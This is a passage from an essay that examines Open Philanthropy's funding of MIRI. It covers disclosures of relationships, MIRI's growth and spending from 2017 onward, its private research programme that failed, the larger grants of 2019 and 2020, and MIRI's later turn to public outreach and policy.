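The reason was that two months earlier, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website, as its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains. The 2016 MIRI page no longer has its disclosure, but riceissa (2017) had recorded who was in it: Beckstead, Dewey, Muehlhauser, Christiano, Steinhardt and Helen Toner, who managed Open Philanthropy's grant process. Rice also recorded an entry with no name. The data do not include the disclosure's wording, so an entry shows only that Open Philanthropy thought a tie was worth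 disclosing.

Other sources describe some of the professional ties. Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy had preferred newer papers in 2016 partly because Christiano had previously worked with MIRI.

These people were central to the decision. Open Philanthropy attributed the judgements in its 2016 write-up mainly to Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, and at least two of those three had an entry, as did at least two of the four technical advisors. Such disclosures were common. Six of the 11 AI grants listed by riceissa had them, and those six made up $36.3 million of the $43.7 million total.

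Open Philanthropy argued that good grant investigators know many people in their field, and that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities. It stopped publishing disclosures because some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few disclosures where people had already discussed the ties in public, or where readers needed the information to understand the case for a grant. The OpenAI page still has one, covering two technical advisors who worked at OpenAI and some close personal ties to Karnofsky.

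Investigators still had to disclose their relationships internally, and the people who approved grants had to consider those relationships before deciding. In his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky admitted that when a grant is hard to separate from the relationships around it, there is a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity. To reduce the risk, he wanted staff to look for the best opposing arguments, understand the main issues themselves, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. Open Philanthropy has since described a stricter procedure, in which investigators update a list of their relationships at least once a year. Its legal team can then require an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. It is unclear how much of this procedure existed in 2017.

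Privacy is a good reason not to disclose friendships and romantic relationships, but a much weaker reason not to disclose former jobs and joint research, which are often public anyway. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* still lists professional ties like these. Open Philanthropy could have kept the professional disclosures and dropped the personal ones.

Keeping them would have been especially useful for the MIRI grant, because outsiders could not check the ties of the anonymous reviewer or of the advisor who had vouched for that person. The write-up was also only a few hundred words long, far shorter than the one for the $500,000 grant. Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant in 2016. But *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner's account of the process, noted in a March 2017 update that it was more likely to do so for larger or more controversial grants, and the MIRI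 grant was both.

None of this shows that MIRI received the grant because of friendship. Many of the same people had produced and published a harsh assessment of its research in 2016.

### The opposite complaint

After the OpenAI grant, a commenter on an effective altruism forum worried about bias in the other direction. All four technical advisors on the 2016 MIRI review either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to AI safety based on it. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have found equally sceptical advisors, such as agent foundations researchers, for the OpenAI grant, and two of its advisors on that grant worked at OpenAI.

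Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning. The critic answered by listing people who had posted on the agent foundations research forum, three of whom had since joined MIRI.

The critic is right to contrast the two grants, although Open Philanthropy did talk to some safety-focused organisations before it funded OpenAI. It is harder to say who should have judged MIRI. People who choose to work on agent foundations mostly believe in it already, as the three who joined MIRI suggest, and most machine learning researchers have built their careers on other approaches. Open Philanthropy could have asked people from both groups and published what each thought. The favourable 2017 review did at least come from a machine learning researcher, which makes it more persuasive than the same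 praise from someone on the critic's list.

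## MIRI's planned growth and what followed

Two months after the grant, MIRI (2017) announced plans to hire around ten new research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. It expected its budget to rise from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It had previously aimed to grow slowly to a budget of $3–4 million and then hold steady at 13 to 17 research staff.

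MIRI had mostly been hiring mathematicians who could do original research without much supervision. It thought it could now grow faster because engineers were easier to find. It offered to pay good applicants whatever they needed. The first two engineers had worked at Google and at a search startup.

### What the engineers were for

MIRI had started moving towards engineering before it got the grant. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had come to think that AI with general, human-like abilities would probably arrive sooner than they had expected. They planned to spend the year exploring new ideas, mostly in private, and to hire engineers who could build and test prototypes.

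Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described MIRI's new programme, which sought a foundation for AI designed from the start to be transparent and easier to align. Most modern AI systems instead learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a very large set of internal numbers a little at a time to reduce errors. These systems often work well, but people struggle to understand how. MIRI's staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares did not expect their programs to compete with ordinary machine learning at practical tasks such as recognising cats in photos.

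MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can think about it clearly because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts.

Open Philanthropy had been influenced by a review of mathematical theory, but the growth it helped to pay for was mostly in engineering. Soares thought the two were closely related. He wrote that anyone who saw no value in logical induction would probably not like the new work either. But someone who admired logical induction might still not like the new work. Anyone with the right training can check the proofs in "Logical Induction", whereas Soares acknowledged that the case for the new programme rested mainly on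 abstract arguments, with little to demonstrate yet.

MIRI also cut back its second agenda, which was closer to current machine learning and had been one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the 2016 grant. In its review of the year, MIRI (2018) said this work had proved less tractable than its other research, and that the researchers on it had moved to other projects.

Agent foundations research continued alongside the new programme. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced four new full-time researchers, including Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote "Logical Induction". It also announced two departures, including that of Jessica Taylor, who had co-written one of the papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016.

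### The other money of 2017

The grant was only part of an exceptional year for MIRI's finances. These were its largest contributions:

| Donor | Amount in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, first instalment | $1.25 million |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.01 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $763,970 |
| Christian Calderon | $367,575 |
| Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, poker players | about $300,000 |
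| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $200,000 |

MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. Open Philanthropy's instalment made up about 21% of that, and cryptocurrency donations about 42%. Open Philanthropy gave $750,000 more than in 2016, which accounts for only about a fifth of the increase.

The December fundraiser alone brought in just over $2.5 million, double MIRI's highest target, with two thirds of it in cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency prices had soared that year, which is a simpler explanation than the grant for why people who owned a lot of it gave so much. The $1.01 million gift also arrived in May, five months before the grant. The grant may still have reassured some of the December donors.

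The grant gave MIRI three years of predictable funding, which a cryptocurrency boom could not, and predictability matters to an organisation about to commit to paying salaries. When MIRI made its plan, it calculated that its reserves and the next $1.25 million instalment would leave it with about nine months of funding at the start of 2019. The instalment would cover a little over four of those months at the budget planned for that year.

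### Plan and result

By its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI had grown by only two research staff, although it still thought it could reach ten (MIRI 2018). A year later it had grown by eight in total, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, bringing the research team to 20 (MIRI 2019). This growth was close to what MIRI had planned, but it cost much more than expected.

| Year | Planned budget | Actual spending | $1.25 million as a share of the plan | As a share of spending |
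|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | about $3.5 million | 45% | 36% |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | about $6 million | 36% | 21% |

MIRI reached its planned 2019 budget a year early, after making two of the ten hires it had planned. It said unexpected donations in 2017 had let it recruit more widely. In 2019 it spent about 70% more than planned, and it estimated that it would spend $6.8 million in 2020.

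Judging from these figures, the research team grew from about 11 people at the end of 2017 to 19 at the end of 2019. Total spending nearly tripled over the same period, from just under $2.1 million a year, so spending per researcher rose from about $190,000 to more than $300,000. This is a crude measure, because the money also paid for offices, administration and events. For instance, MIRI ran eight workshops in 2019, and some attendees took jobs at other AI safety organisations.

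MIRI spent a little over $17 million from 2018 to 2020, compared with the conservative estimate of about $7.5 million it had given Open Philanthropy. The 2017 grant was meant to cover half of MIRI's spending but covered a little over a fifth. The grant was not the main cause of the growth, although Open Philanthropy soon gave a lot more.

Other donors did not always give as much as MIRI sought. Its 2018 fundraiser closed at $946,981, short of its second target of $1.2 million (MIRI 2018).

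### Research that outsiders could not see

In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, usually an expected benefit to safety. It had been moving toward this policy since early 2017.

Soares's main worry was that a better understanding of how to aim powerful AI might also help people build it sooner. He compared the discoveries MIRI might make to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large an error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and MIRI could safely publish discoveries like that. Probability theory can't identify a cat in a photo by itself, but it was central to developing the machine learning systems that can. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which of the two a new idea would resemble.

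Soares also had more ordinary reasons. Researchers said they thought more freely when they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders got much from half-finished ideas.

He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit and would get less criticism from other scientists, and that donors would find it harder to judge whether its work was worth supporting. The last drawback should have been a serious problem for Open Philanthropy, which had spent much of 2016 trying to make that judgment.

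### Two larger grants

In February 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended that Good Ventures give MIRI another $2,112,500 over two years, on top of what remained of the 2017 grant. It raised the amount to $2,652,500 in November. MIRI (2019) calculated that Open Philanthropy's support would rise from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019, not counting the November increase.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750 over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and money still due from 2019 to provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy generally preferred a share of one-half. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was originally going to provide about $1.46 million of the grant, but Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with him and found the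 money elsewhere.

A committee, rather than a single grant investigator, decided the size of both grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that staff and trusted outside advisors read material from several grantees, discussed it, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals, so one enthusiastic member could raise a grant substantially. If four members propose $1 million for a group and a fifth proposes $6 million, the group gets $2 million, whereas a majority vote would probably have given it $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging partly to leave room for individual judgement.

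Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the thorough reassessment it had planned in 2016. In its short write-ups of the 2019 and 2020 grants, it stated only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and Good Ventures repeats this in its own 2020 entry. Open Philanthropy may have reassessed MIRI privately. But when it described the committee, it admitted that it was not giving these grantees as much oversight and vetting as it would ideally like. It also thought that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations had gone deeper than they had.

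This was honest to publish, and it is fairly damning. Open Philanthropy had expected to stop funding MIRI by about 2019 unless the case for its research grew stronger. Instead, it recommended $10.4 million in 2019 and 2020, nearly three times the 2017 grant, while MIRI was keeping most of its new research private. The committee may have had good evidence that outsiders hadn't seen, but it isn't in the public record.

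### The new programme fails

At the end of 2019, Soares described progress as steady but slower than expected. He was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own confusions, but he expected exciting results reasonably soon. MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

By December 2020 Soares had changed his mind. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Slow progress was part of the reason for the change, because Soares believed that alignment researchers were working to a deadline and that a project moving too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually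 succeed. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others began looking for something new.

MIRI spent about $7.7 million that year, more than the $6.8 million it had estimated, partly because it moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy had awarded its largest grant to MIRI less than a year before Soares gave his verdict.

A funder that expects most of its grants to fail should not be embarrassed when one does, and MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure plainly. But keeping the details of the research private made the failure worse, because outsiders probably learned very little about which ideas did not work.

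The mathematical research did better, or at least produced more results. In 2020, Scott Garrabrant published work on "Cartesian frames", a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world around it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner considers. Kosoy had also used methods from "Logical Induction" to study forecasting problems that have nothing to do with logic.

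Five years later, during an online discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, someone asked for a list of its recent outputs and budgets. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI mainly wanted donors who would fund a range of unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without a full justification of every one. This is close to Open Philanthropy's argument for hits-based giving, but it depends heavily on the funder trusting the people involved. Asked which projects had succeeded and which had failed, the employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" that had produced a lot of good research. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but said it had resulted in essentially nothing.

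### From research to public warning

In 2018, Soares insisted that MIRI was doing research and would leave outreach to others. MIRI now does mostly outreach and policy work. It presented this change as in character, since it wanted to be an organisation that drops a belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong.

MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022. It now argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die, and that governments should agree to stop the race to build it. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book on this theme, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A communications team of about seven people works to alert the public. A governance team works out how countries could monitor AI chips and enforce a halt, and has drafted an international agreement. MIRI still supports a small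 amount of technical alignment research. In 2026, it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

MIRI has stayed at roughly the size it reached by 2019. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020, and about $7.1 million in 2025. It did not run a fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, thanks mainly to large gifts in 2020 and 2021. It had planned one for 2024 but still had more than two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its largest contributors, starting with an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, followed by Open Philanthropy.

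### Did Open Philanthropy keep giving?

The running totals that MIRI publishes for its donors give a rough answer. In November 2021, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed Open Philanthropy's total as $14,758,050, almost exactly the sum of its four general support grants from 2016 to 2020 and a $150,000 grant in 2018 to support programmers and others considering a move into AI safety. By April 2026, the listed total had risen by $1,167,093 to $15,925,143.

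The difference most likely comes from grants to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $50,000 through MIRI in 2020, and has since given it $345,000 for a survey of AI experts and $620,000 for general support in 2023. If all three grants passed through MIRI and entered the total after November 2021, they would explain about $1 million of the increase and leave about $150,000 unexplained. Neither organisation has confirmed this.

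Even if the whole increase was for MIRI's own work, it would come to less than $300,000 a year, or about 4% of MIRI's spending. Open Philanthropy's regular support for MIRI had therefore more or less ended after the 2020 grant.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That donation is too large to be part of Open Philanthropy's listed total. An anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million. The 2025 fundraiser had brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This was well short of the $6 million target but more successful than any previous MIRI fundraiser. Together, these donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI had already projected spending about $8 million in 2026, mostly on communications,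 governance and operations.
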